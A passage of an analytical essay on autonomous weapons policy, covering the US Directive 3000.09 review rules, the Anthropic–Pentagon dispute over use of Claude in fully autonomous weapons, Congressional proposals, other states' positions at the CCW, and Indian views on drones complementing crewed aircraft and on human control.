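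The directive's rule on time and area resembles the ICRC's limits on duration and area, except that the commander chooses the figures. If the commander intends a nine-hour search over a populated coast, a munition that keeps to those nine hours satisfies the rule. Other parts of the directive, or the law of war, might still prohibit the mission.

The directive also requires the department to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. That is reasonable, because every weapon sometimes hits the wrong thing, but officials have to decide what level is acceptable.

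### Which weapons need senior approval

Unless one of four exemptions applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking American officer, take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

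Before development, the three officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgement and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that the developers have a plan to test it. Before fielding, they check that people have shown they can exercise this judgement with the controls, training and tactics they will use, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers complete a preliminary review before the development decision and a full one before the fielding decision. An approved weapon may have to repeat the whole process if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

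The exemptions are easier to follow with examples.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes on a radar the pilot selected | No | Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode |
| Supervised gun defending a crewed ship against missiles | No | Local defence of people against attacking equipment |
| Supervised gun defending an uncrewed boat on operations against drones | No | Defence of a deployed uncrewed vessel against equipment |
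| Radio-frequency device that selects vehicles and stalls their engines | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Munition that searches an area for any enemy radar | Yes | Selects targets, and is not defensive |
| Drone intended to work both with operator selection and without it | Yes | Has an autonomous mode |
| Supervised gun that selects people approaching a base | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only equipment |

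The last row matters for the debate about machines that target people. All the exemptions for autonomous weapons are limited to what the directive calls "materiel" targets, so an autonomous weapon that selects people always needs senior approval. Like the ICRC, the directive treats such weapons as more sensitive, but it does not prohibit them.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on their intended use, so a drone that can select its own targets may still avoid the review. To prevent abuse, the directive requires officials to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. Commanders need approval to later use or modify the weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption. The Congressional Research Service describes the senior review as applying to "covered autonomous and semi-autonomous systems", which could mislead readers, since the directive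 exempts weapons that are only semi-autonomous.

In cases of "urgent military need", the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review. A waiver removes the need for the two senior approvals, but not the requirements for human judgement, testing and a separate legal review, which are set out elsewhere in the directive. The directive sets no limit on how long a waiver can last. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the U.S. Congress required the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days after granting any waiver, and to give its rationale, the weapon it covers and how long it should last. The provision does not give Congress the power to block a waiver.

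### Two common mistakes about American policy

American policy neither requires a human in the loop nor forbids autonomous weapons, though people often say it does. The Congressional Research Service states that the policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon released the 2023 edition of the directive, Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for it, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The policy also has a review process in which three officials approve autonomous weapons, which would be unnecessary if a person had to approve each strike.

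The directive allows weapons that operators cannot override, and only its operator-supervised class is defined by the ability to intervene. The Lieber Institute's essay, though careful, overstates the requirement when it says that commanders and operators must in practice keep the ability to intervene and override.

The Pentagon added to the confusion in June 2026, when an official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This may describe how the department uses its newer software, but the directive does not require it, and it does not describe a ship's gun in automatic mode. The same Bloomberg report, which NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, revealed that the military had revised its targeting doctrine in April without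 announcing it. The new text describes a future move from systems in which people initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

The directive seems not to have changed. The Pentagon did not revise it in 2025, and the January 2023 edition was still the latest public one in early December 2026. The deadline for an update, set in the White House memorandum of 5 June, had passed three months earlier. The memorandum also orders annual reviews. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days, so Congress could know of a new edition before the public does.

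The memorandum gives little indication of what an update would contain, and officials could cite it in support of either a looser directive or a somewhat stricter one. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but also for AI that is controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, that he was worried a rapid revision might shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

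### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The AI company Anthropic did not want to rely on the directive. According to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), Hegseth told his department on 9 January 2026 to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused to remove those limits.

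Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained its terms in a public statement on 26 February. He defined "fully autonomous weapons" as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He called partially autonomous weapons such as those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and thought that fully autonomous ones might also prove critical. But he objected to using fully autonomous weapons yet, because he considered current AI models too unreliable and said that proper safeguards did not exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

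The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, stated the department's terms the same day. He wrote that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in using AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said the department wanted to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

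Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about the weapons as well as the written terms, because "human involvement" is much broader than a human in the loop. If a commander chooses an area and a class of target, then launches a drone that finds its own targets, the commander's involvement counts as human judgement under American policy. The same drone is fully autonomous by Amodei's definition, because nobody approves the target or can stop the strike. Anthropic's exclusion would have ruled out using Claude in that drone, but the Pentagon's assurance would not.

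They also disagreed about who should set the limit. The Pentagon can fairly argue that a missile manufacturer does not choose its customer's targets, and that an elected government should decide, within the law, how the armed forces fight. Anthropic can reply that a supplier may refuse to sell a product for a use in which it thinks the product will fail. The directive's tests should in theory catch an unreliable model. But the Pentagon can rewrite the directive or waive the senior review, whereas it could not have changed the contract without Anthropic's consent.

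After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against it, and in March the company sued. The Lieber Institute notes that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon referred instead to existing policy requirements for human control. That wording gives less protection than it may suggest, because Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement and deliberately does not impose a general requirement of human control.

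The June memorandum then turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, prevent its use or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reads this as directed at companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products.

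### What Congress might add

Senators introduced several bills in early June 2026, which Liang attributes to growing unease over the administration's changes to Pentagon policy on AI. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June would ban the use of AI for targeting nuclear weapons. Two days later, in the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), Mark Kelly proposed requirements for human judgement in the use of force by autonomous weapons, and on 8 June Adam Schiff introduced a bill on their design and safety. Small Wars Journal reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee included provisions from these efforts in its draft of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027, which it approved by 18 votes to 9. Much of the text came from a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with substantial parts of Kelly's.

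The draft bill described in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) is less strict than the headline suggests. It would prohibit the use of AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", which would write the standard of Directive 3000.09 into law. The Pentagon could then no longer drop the standard by issuing a new directive, but the law would share the directive's weakness, the word "appropriate".

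The more demanding part is the list of features that the draft would require. According to Liang, weapons would have to:

- allow operators to supervise them;
- include some method of intervening or terminating;
- have a fail-safe that enables manual control;
- give controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

If these rules applied to every autonomous weapon, they could exclude a munition like Harpy, which nobody can recall after launch. This would change American policy far more than the ban in the headline. But Liang describes the draft as largely supportive of lethal autonomous weapons, and the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. It is unclear how the Pentagon would reconcile the rules with this support for autonomous weapons.

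The draft would also write the existing review process into law, prohibit autonomous technology from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and create a repository of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's office of operational testing would check that the weapons work as expected, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The House version would leave more to the Pentagon, instructing it to update its own policy while considering many of the same issues. But it reaches well beyond weapons that fire by themselves. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a provision for guidelines on AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about the use of force, including decision-support systems.

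None of this appears to have become law by early December 2026. In October, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* still treated the final defence act as pending. In a memo of 3 December, the Pentagon planned further work with Congress that month on powers for a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about whether the act would support the command. Hegseth wants it in place by October 2027, so the armed forces are reorganising around autonomous weapons while Congress and the Pentagon are still working on the rules.

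### Russia, Israel, Turkey and China

As the November review conference opened, WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* reported that the United States, Russia and Israel were set to oppose a treaty with binding rules. The United States proposed spending five years drafting non-binding guidelines instead. At least 50 countries, including France and Germany, wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. At the March meeting of the Geneva expert group, the American delegation had rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care".

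Russia's submissions in Geneva rest more on sovereignty. Russia accepts that people should control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. It regards existing law as sufficient. It has also argued that banning weapons that have no working examples would be premature, and that nobody can cleanly separate military autonomy from civilian technology. The argument about working examples has become much weaker since the reports from Ukraine, and it depends on a narrow definition. Russia has described autonomous weapons as unmanned devices "other than ordnance" that need no operator, which could exclude loitering munitions.

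Israel's position is close to the American one. Israel prefers the term "judgement" to "control". It argues that the law of war already regulates autonomous weapons and that a new treaty would ignore their military and humanitarian advantages. Israeli industry has sold Harpy for decades, so Israel also has more to lose from a broad definition of autonomous weapons than a state that only plans to build them.

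Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2, has argued that states cannot sensibly prohibit a category of weapon until they have defined it, and that the discussion belongs in the CCW, where any party can block an outcome. Its position is less categorical than Russia's, because an agreed definition would in principle remove the objection. Turkey does not defend weapons without human control, so in theory it could support a narrow rule.

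China says that it supports a ban, but its definition leaves very little to prohibit. In a position paper of 2018 it listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons:

1. The weapon carries enough force to kill.
2. No person intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
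5. It learns from its environment, and its capabilities grow beyond what people expected.

In 2022 China proposed banning weapons that meet all five of these conditions as "unacceptable", while permitting highly autonomous ones that stay under human control and that people can stop. Harpy meets the first condition and, after launch, probably the second and third. But it attacks only sources of radar signals and does not learn, so it would not count as unacceptable. An army would have little use for a weapon that met all five, and the law of war already forbids weapons that cannot be directed at a military target. The ban would therefore require China to give up almost nothing, and it would not cover the weapons that worry the ICRC.

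### Does "appropriate" set a minimum?

The main criticism of the American standard is that "appropriate" sets no minimum, so it is hard to name a mission that the standard alone would forbid. One official could find a nine-hour search over a populated coast inappropriate and reject the munition designed for it, but a successor could approve the same munition. The law of war would still apply to the mission. The directive adds a procedure, but how much it prevents depends on the officials who carry it out.

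The Lieber Institute paper is fairly sympathetic to the American position but shares this concern. It cites reports from Gaza that Israeli operators spent about twenty seconds on each target proposed by an AI system. A person approved every strike, so requiring approval would not have helped. But if twenty seconds can pass for human judgement, the word "appropriate" needs specific requirements to support it. The paper suggests minimum review procedures, software whose outputs are easier to understand, and stricter control for high-risk functions. Without such safeguards, it warns, the standard may become "more formal than substantive".

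The United States replies that one fixed rule cannot fit every case. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, with no civilians nearby, and could die waiting for someone to approve each shot. An officer planning a strike in a city may have hours to decide, with apartment blocks all around the target. A rule strict enough for the city would disable the ship's defences, and loosening it to suit the ship would leave strikes in the city almost unrestricted. The Lieber Institute draws a similar contrast between counter-drone defence and a loitering munition in a complex urban area.

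The reply is correct for a single rule, but states could adopt several. Directive 3000.09 already separates local defence against equipment from other uses in its rules on which weapons need senior review, and it could set minimum levels of control for the same categories. The ICRC's scheme also has different rules for different targets and situations. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, has suggested that American law require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with an exclusion for time-critical defences and a waiver for operational commanders.

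Five seconds is an arbitrary figure, and an operator could easily spend that time looking at a misleading picture. Still, the proposal shows that a legislature can set a minimum without disarming a ship under attack. Defenders of the directive can respond that categories blur in practice, as when drones attack an air base at the edge of a city, and that a treaty written around today's weapons would be very difficult to amend. These are better reasons to put detailed figures in national rules or a technical annex, and to review them often, than to have no minimum for any category. The United States could accept limits on long searches near civilians and keep all its missile defences, but it would lose the freedom to lift those limits in a war that was going badly.

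## India's view that drones complement crewed platforms

The American debate is about what a person must decide before a weapon fires, while Indian commanders more often discuss whether drones will replace crewed aircraft, ships and tanks. They usually say that drones will add to crewed platforms (which they call "manned") and fight beside them. Many also want people to stay in or on the loop, but drones could complement crewed platforms without that human control.

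Air Chief Marshal A. P. Singh, then head of the Indian Air Force, argued that drones complement crewed platforms. On 9 August 2025, three months after a short conflict with Pakistan, he warned against drawing the wrong lessons from it. He said drones alone would not win wars because a country also needs bigger weapons with longer range. Business Today's *IAF chief warns* (2025) quoted him calling drones "more of a nuisance or for very short range small targets".

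Singh thought more highly of drones by 15 May 2026, when he told a seminar in Delhi that they had gone from eyes in the sky to "claws in the sky", according to NDTV's *Drones Are Like "Claws In The Sky" Now*. He still concluded that the future lay in crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together. Zee News' *Evolutionary, not revolutionary* (2026) reported that he called drones "evolutionary" and ruled out a separate drone force at the air force's annual press conference on 3 October. He wanted drones, aircraft and other weapons to operate as one system.

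A single command is also meant to prevent friendly fire. Singh reminded the May seminar of the three American F-15E fighters that went down over Kuwait on 1 March, apparently because of friendly fire. Large numbers of drones in the same airspace would make such accidents more likely unless everyone knew where everyone else was.

The closest thing to official policy is the air force's statements at its first "Dronathon", a demonstration of Indian drones at the Pokhran range in September 2026. The air force views unmanned systems as an important complement to manned aviation, according to Indian Defense News' *IAF Showcases 'Vayu UTtaM' At Dronathon 2026* (2026). Air Marshal Premkumar Krishnaswamy, who is responsible for weapon systems at air headquarters, said at the event that unmanned systems were coming into use "not as a replacement for the manned capability but to team with it" (Asianet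 Newsable, *IAF organises first 'Dronathon-2026' to boost unmanned capabilities*, 2026). These statements represent only the air force's position and do not bind the army or the navy.

Retired officers hold similar views, but they speak only for themselves. General Anil Chauhan, who had left the Indian military's most senior post, Chief of Defence Staff, defended tanks and aircraft carriers in August 2026. According to The Week's *Drones are changing warfare. Are tanks and aircraft carriers still relevant?* (2026), he thinks tanks will stay useful if they have protection against attack from above and carry drones that let them find and hit enemy armour at several times today's range of three to four kilometres. He also argues that a carrier's visible presence deters enemies and projects power in peacetime, which submarines cannot fully do. Those peacetime uses may justify owning a carrier,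 but they have no bearing on whether it would survive drones and missiles in a war.

### Payload, range and cost

Pankaj Dhiman, a serving group captain who commanded a fighter squadron, made the fullest argument that drones complement crewed aircraft in *Manned Fighter and Unmanned Systems* (2025), an article in an Indian defence journal. He compares three ways to build an air force: prioritise fighters and use drones mainly in support, move directly to drones, or develop both for every role. He recommends prioritising fighters until 2030 and developing both for every role afterwards, with crewed fighters keeping command in both periods. The complement view therefore includes quite different forces, and even its defenders expect the mix to change.

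His first reason is payload. He puts the average load of a fighter at three tonnes, and of an unmanned aircraft at one. He then works out what it costs to deliver a tonne of weapons in a war where the enemy shoots down some of the aircraft:

cost per tonne = price of the aircraft × share lost per mission ÷ payload in tonnes

Dhiman prices the fighter at Rs 1,000 crore (a crore is ten million) and an equivalent drone at half that. If 5 per cent of missions end in a loss, each aircraft lasts 20 missions on average. Over those missions, the fighter delivers 60 tonnes at roughly Rs 16 crore a tonne, and the drone delivers 20 tonnes at Rs 25 crore a tonne. Dhiman calls the fighter nearly twice as cost-effective, although his figures make it about one and a half times as cost-effective. If fighters are lost on only 2 per cent of missions and drones on 5 per cent, the fighter is nearly four times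 as cost-effective.

The result depends heavily on the price of the drone. At equal loss rates, a drone with a third of the fighter's payload breaks even if it costs a third as much, and a cheaper drone does better than the fighter. Dhiman's assumption has some support, since he puts an American MQ-9B at about Rs 900 crore and India's Tejas light fighter at Rs 550 crore. But the MQ-9B is a large reusable drone, and much of the recent change in warfare comes from small one-way drones.

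Whether drones are a cheap substitute for bombers depends mostly on the defences they face. If a one-way drone costs Rs 0.3 crore and carries 50 kilograms of explosive, twenty can carry a tonne for Rs 6 crore, far less than the fighter costs, even without its bombs. But if defenders shoot down nine in ten, delivering a tonne takes 200 drones and Rs 60 crore. Dhiman cites a Ukrainian claim to have shot down nearly 90 per cent of Russia's Shahed drones, so that loss rate is realistic.

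Tonnage is also a poor measure of military value. Singh made a related point about defence against drones in May, when he said that what matters is the cost of the weapon's target. A small warhead that destroys a radar may be worth more than a tonne of bombs that land in a field. The calculation also omits the cost of losing a pilot, a loss that Dhiman recognises but does not put a figure on.

Singh's remark about "very short range" is the weakest part of this argument. It is true of the small quadcopters that infantry use, but Russia flies Shaheds hundreds of kilometres into Ukraine, and the main drone in India's own teaming programme is meant to strike targets nearly 700 kilometres inside enemy territory.

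The concern about drones' survival is better founded. Dhiman notes that Turkish TB2 drones flew much less over Ukraine after heavy losses, which suggests that slow, medium-sized drones do badly against modern air defences. He also reports that nearly 3,000 unmanned aircraft were lost in that war, compared with about 300 crewed ones. That comparison shows little without the number of missions each type flew, and armies send drones on missions where they expect to lose them. Singh told the May seminar that survival in battle was still a concern for drones.

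### Jamming, judgement and sixth-generation fighters

An enemy can jam a drone's data link or feed it false signals, while a trained crew can continue the mission when its communications fail. Dhiman considers this a major advantage of crewed fighters and cites Russian interference with drones in Ukraine and Syria. The argument applies strongly to remotely piloted drones but much less to drones that can finish a mission alone, so jamming is a reason to buy drones with more autonomy as well as to keep pilots. Jamming also threatens the teaming of crewed fighters with drones, because a pilot who commands a drone hundreds of kilometres ahead needs a data link too.

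Dhiman's argument about judgement uses the OODA loop, a model of combat by the American airpower theorist John Boyd, in which a fighter must observe, orient, decide and act faster than the enemy. Dhiman accepts that machines may equal or beat people at observing. He thinks they fail at orienting, or understanding why something is happening, especially in situations absent from their training data. This matters to India because much of its military activity occurs in what he calls "No War No Peace", where it must identify an ambiguous threat and respond without starting a war. He cites the crises with Pakistan over Balakot in 2019 and with China in eastern Ladakh in 2020.

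Dhiman mistakenly groups remotely piloted aircraft with autonomous ones. A remote pilot also exercises human judgement, and can watch a suspicious convoy for hours while a fighter pilot runs short of fuel. Dhiman argues that distance detaches operators from the realities of war and may weaken their ethical judgement, though he grants that a fighter pilot firing from long range may be similarly detached. Crewed aircraft also carry their own risk of escalation. After the Balakot strike, Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot, whose return became an urgent political problem for both governments. The loss of a drone would have been far easier for them to ignore.

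Singh also argues that foreign design houses would not spend so much on sixth-generation fighters, all of which he described as manned, if drones were about to replace them. This is reasonable evidence of what other air forces expect. But air forces can be wrong, and they are run largely by people who have flown fighters. A new fighter also takes so long to develop that the spending is better evidence of what they expect in the 2040s than of what they think about drones today.

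Those programmes were designed for teaming in any case. Harvard's Belfer Center describes the American one as pairing semi-autonomous drones with piloted aircraft such as the new F-47. Older fighters can also team with drones. D'Urso reported in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (2026) that the pilot of an F-22, a fighter in service for about two decades, took control of a YFQ-44A drone in flight in early October 2026. The spending therefore supports Singh's view that crewed and uncrewed aircraft will work together, but it doesn't show how many crewed aircraft a future force will need.

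Retired Air Marshal Anil Chopra shares Singh's conclusion but gave evidence against relying on the American example. In an interview with Javaria Rana, *The future isn't manned vs unmanned* (2026), he said the US Air Force expects that by 2040 unmanned systems may be able to perform every role. He does not think crewed aircraft will disappear. He points out that countries still build tanks, although people declared them obsolete when drones began to destroy them in Ukraine.

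### Dixit's dissent

Air Marshal Ashutosh Dixit, who spoke at the same seminar as Singh in May, was sceptical of this view. He was then Chief of Integrated Defence Staff, the officer who coordinates the three services. He said that unmanned aircraft were "already replacing manned aircraft in an increasing variety of roles", according to ThePrint's *Drones no longer enablers, they’re replacing manned aircraft roles* (2026). He expected autonomous machines to dominate every battlefield and people to rise to command autonomous operations.

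Dixit's main reason was that commanders could once afford either a few accurate weapons or many inaccurate ones, but a country can now launch hundreds of individually guided drones, each for a fraction of the price of a conventional guided bomb. He said that Russia had launched more than 56,000 drone attacks on Ukraine in 2025 and had used more than 500 drones on each of 15 separate nights. Sensors have also made it very hard to concentrate conventional forces undetected.

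Dixit and Singh disagree less than the headline suggests, because Dixit was talking about roles and Singh about the whole force. Drones can take over long surveillance flights and attacks on radars while crewed fighters still patrol the border and intercept intruders. Both men also said that drones had become a means of attack in their own right. They differ on where they expect this to lead. If drones keep taking over roles one at a time, "complement" may accurately describe the force in 2026 but be a poor guide to what India should buy for 2045. The Russian figures and Singh's list of fighter programmes are not enough to settle whether that will happen.

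### Operation Sindoor

Both men cited Operation Sindoor, the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. India began it early on 7 May with strikes on what it called terrorist infrastructure in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir, in retaliation for an attack at Pahalgam. It ended on the evening of 10 May, after nearly 88 hours.

India used loitering munitions alongside fighters and other precision weapons. Singh said in October 2026 that the munitions had created chaos and destroyed some of Pakistan's air-defence equipment. Chopra judged the munitions highly effective against valuable targets that India had to hit quickly. According to Dixit, drones became a "weapon of choice" in an India-Pakistan conflict for the first time. Singh calls the change evolutionary, partly because India's air force had owned such munitions for decades. It bought the Israeli Harpy in the late 1990s and the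 Harop in 2009.

The episode fits both views. The munitions complemented the crewed aircraft and missiles that followed by destroying air defences first. But they also replaced crewed aircraft in attacking those defences, which used to be one of the most dangerous jobs for fighter crews.

For India's defence, Singh credited the air force's integrated command and control system, which coordinated the response to waves of Pakistani drones. He said none of Pakistan's drones or other weapons had landed on target. This seems too sweeping, since Pakistan claims to have hit several Indian bases and an Indian military briefing on 10 May 2025 acknowledged limited damage at some air stations.

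The two governments also disagree about how many aircraft each side lost. In August 2025 Singh said that Indian surface-to-air missiles had shot down at least five Pakistani fighters and one large aircraft, which was hit from about 300 kilometres away. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, denied that India had hit any Pakistani aircraft. Pakistan claims to have shot down at least five Indian fighters and dozens of Israeli-made drones. India has admitted losing some aircraft but has not said how many.

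These disputes limit what anyone can learn from Sindoor about the right mix of forces. Heavy fighter losses would strengthen the case for sending drones first, and heavy losses among the loitering munitions would support Singh's doubts about their survival. Neither government has released enough evidence to calculate a loss rate for the fighters or the munitions.

### The 2026 roadmap and the missing squadrons

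By September 2026 Dixit had become Vice Chief of the Air Staff, and he released the air force's roadmap for unmanned systems at the Dronathon. It sets requirements for 16 platform families in four tiers, which Asianet Newsable lists as strategic, operational, tactical and "distributed/attritable". Attritable drones are cheap enough for a commander to accept losing them. The roadmap also covers engines, sensors, payloads, communication links, autonomy and electronic warfare, areas where India has depended most on imports, according to Rana's *Explained* (2026).

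Companies must pass verification and sign non-disclosure agreements to receive a copy, so outsiders cannot easily check which of the 16 families are armed or whether any are meant to select their own targets. An air vice marshal who handles remote operations told industry that unmanned and autonomous systems were becoming central to how the air force plans and conducts operations, which sounds more ambitious than complementing crewed platforms.

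India urgently needs aircraft of any kind. Rana counts 29 fighter squadrons, nearly a third below the sanctioned strength of 42.5. The air force had 31 in January 2025. India has ordered 180 Tejas Mk-1A fighters, but deliveries had not begun when Singh gave an interview for Business Standard's *For the IAF, jointness has never been a new idea* (2026), published on 10 November. At about 18 aircraft per squadron, the whole order would fill ten squadrons, too few to close the gap, and older fighters will retire in the meantime.

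The shortage of fighters gives the air force a reason to deny that drones can replace them, since a finance ministry that believed they could might cut the order. Officers' testimony therefore calls for some caution, though they may still be right. The shortage also gives India a reason to use drones as a stopgap, but its large drones are late too. In January 2024 the government dropped its TAPAS surveillance drone from priority development after it fell short of its altitude and endurance targets, and the first of 31 American MQ-9Bs is not expected until 2029.

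### How a fighter and a drone would work together

India puts the view that drones complement crewed platforms into practice through crewed-uncrewed teaming. Its main programme is the Combat Air Teaming System (CATS) of Hindustan Aeronautics Limited (HAL), a state-owned manufacturer. The central aircraft is the Warrior, a stealthy jet drone of the type often called a "loyal wingman". HAL showed a mock-up in 2021 and ran the engine of a full-scale demonstrator on the ground in January 2025. In April 2026, Indian Defense News' *HAL's CATS Warrior UCAV Moves Towards Flight Readiness* (2026) still forecast a first flight that year, but the aircraft does not appear to have flown by early December. HAL plans to unveil a larger version, 14.7 metres long instead of 9.1, at the Aero India show in 2027, according to Indian Defense News' *HAL To Unveil Expanded CATS Portfolio At Aero India 2027* (2026).

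What follows is therefore a design that nobody has yet tried in combat. A mission would go roughly like this:

1. The Warrior takes off by itself and joins a crewed Tejas before the enemy can detect them.
2. The Tejas pilot acts as mission commander and gives the Warrior a task, such as scouting, jamming a radar or attacking an airfield. One pilot may command several Warriors.
3. The Tejas stays back, perhaps inside Indian territory, while the Warrior flies ahead and handles its own flying.
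4. The Warrior's radar and cameras send information back to the pilot. A HAL test pilot called it a "sensor amplifier" in Parakala's *Aero India 2021* (2021).
5. The Warrior attacks with air-to-air missiles or with a weapon designed to damage airfields.
6. If it survives, it flies home and lands by itself.

The division of labour is clear until the fifth step, because HAL and the trade press do not specify who releases the weapon. Business Standard's *CATS Warrior* (2025) describes both a Tejas controlling the drones and drones carrying out strikes autonomously. *Man-Machine Teams*, in the Indian defence magazine FORCE, describes pilots controlling the Warrior and stresses the value of human decision-making and intuition, but a pilot could supply these by choosing the mission while leaving the release to software.

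Suppose a pilot orders the Warrior to attack aircraft parked at an enemy base. The pilot could be in, on or out of the loop when the Warrior picks an aircraft and fires. Leaving the pilot out of the loop is much less troubling if the target is a runway the pilot has already chosen, because the Warrior then doesn't select the target and is closer to a cruise missile.

Dhiman recommends giving drones a high degree of autonomy for surveillance but keeping a human in the loop when they use weapons. He cites an American research programme in which people select and rank targets while the machine handles tactical manoeuvres. His recommendation is not a published specification for CATS.

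The same programme includes swarm drones, of which a Tejas could carry 12 and a larger Su-30MKI 16. As Defense Update described the concept in 2021, the drones would fly ahead, share data and use AI to find air-defence missiles, radars and parked aircraft. Each drone would then receive a target, but Defense Update did not specify whether a person or the swarm's software would assign it. If the software does and nobody can call off the attack, humans are out of the loop by any definition, even though the swarm still complements the crewed fighter that launched it. An air force that instead replaced every fighter with remotely piloted drones, with operators approving each shot, would reject the complement position but keep a human in the loop for every strike.

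## India on human control and a treaty

Air Chief Marshal Singh described human control in two different ways within a year. In August 2025, Business Today quoted him as saying that AI would help people decide, "but as a decision-maker, man has to remain in the loop". NDTV reported that in May 2026 he told the Delhi seminar that there might be only a man on the loop, though man could not be "out of the loop totally".

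Suppose an Indian loitering munition is circling an enemy airfield that also handles civilian flights, and its software has classified a parked aircraft as a fighter. Singh's 2025 formula requires the munition to wait until an operator approves the attack, while his 2026 formula allows it to dive unless the operator stops it. If the aircraft is really an airliner and the operator is busy with five other munitions, the airliner survives under the 2025 formula but probably not under the 2026 one. The 2026 formula appeals to an air force because one operator can run many more weapons without having to approve each attack.

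Singh's reasons changed too. In 2025 he said that people had to stay in the loop for ethical reasons, because "you can't blame the machine for taking a wrong decision". In 2026 he said he did not think forces would be at the stage of removing people "in next decade or so". Better technology could make that forecast obsolete without resolving his earlier ethical objection.

Singh drew too strong a conclusion from that argument, however. If the munition destroys an airliner, a court can blame the commander who launched it, whether or not anyone approved the dive. The need for someone to blame is a reason to keep a commander responsible, as American policy does, but only a weak reason to require approval of each strike. Both of Singh's statements were spoken remarks, and the air force may not have changed any rule between them.

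General N. S. Raja Subramani, who followed Chauhan as Chief of Defence Staff, used a third wording in a speech that Mint reported around the start of October 2026. He said that no force could survive without AI, but that the armed forces had to ensure "the final decision is left with the commander". He was talking mostly about networks that bring data to a commander in near real time, so he may have been thinking more of decision-support systems than of weapons. For a weapon, "the final decision" could mean approving a strike or ordering a launch, and only approving the strike keeps a human in the loop.

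Subramani also wanted AI "at the edge", with the units doing the fighting, so that it would keep working when communications failed. This is compatible with his formula if a local commander is still in charge of the unit. But if the AI is aboard a munition that has lost its link, no commander can decide whether to attack a target it finds afterwards.

### Responsibility without approval

India's diplomats speak more about responsibility than about keeping a human "in the loop". On 15 June 2026, Ambassador Charanjeet Singh told a UN meeting in Geneva that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", according to NDTV. He also said people must preserve human judgement and oversight "throughout the AI lifecycle".

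These words commit India to less than they seem to, because they establish who must answer for a strike but leave open who must approve it. A commander who sends a munition to hunt for radars is responsible for what it hits, even if he does not approve the individual target. States that otherwise disagree about autonomous weapons can therefore accept them. The CCW's members, including the United States and Russia, had already agreed in 2019 that accountability cannot pass to machines, as one of eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. The African group, which wants treaty negotiations, said much the same about responsibility in August 2026.

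India's ambassador to the UN in New York, Parvathaneni Harish, repeated the position at the Security Council on 24 November. ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reports his view that human judgement and oversight must remain central and that responsibility must always rest with humans. ETV Bharat's Hindi report of the speech adds that this judgement should take account of the operational context and the weapon's characteristics, a qualification missing from the English report. With that qualification, India could accept close supervision of a drone over a city but very little of a gun defending a ship.

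India is stricter about nuclear weapons. On 19 October 2026, Manish Tewari, a member of parliament, told a UN disarmament committee that humans should decide whether to use them. His words quoted in News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) concern only nuclear weapons, although the headline could suggest that India wants the same rule for every weapon.

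### What binds the armed forces

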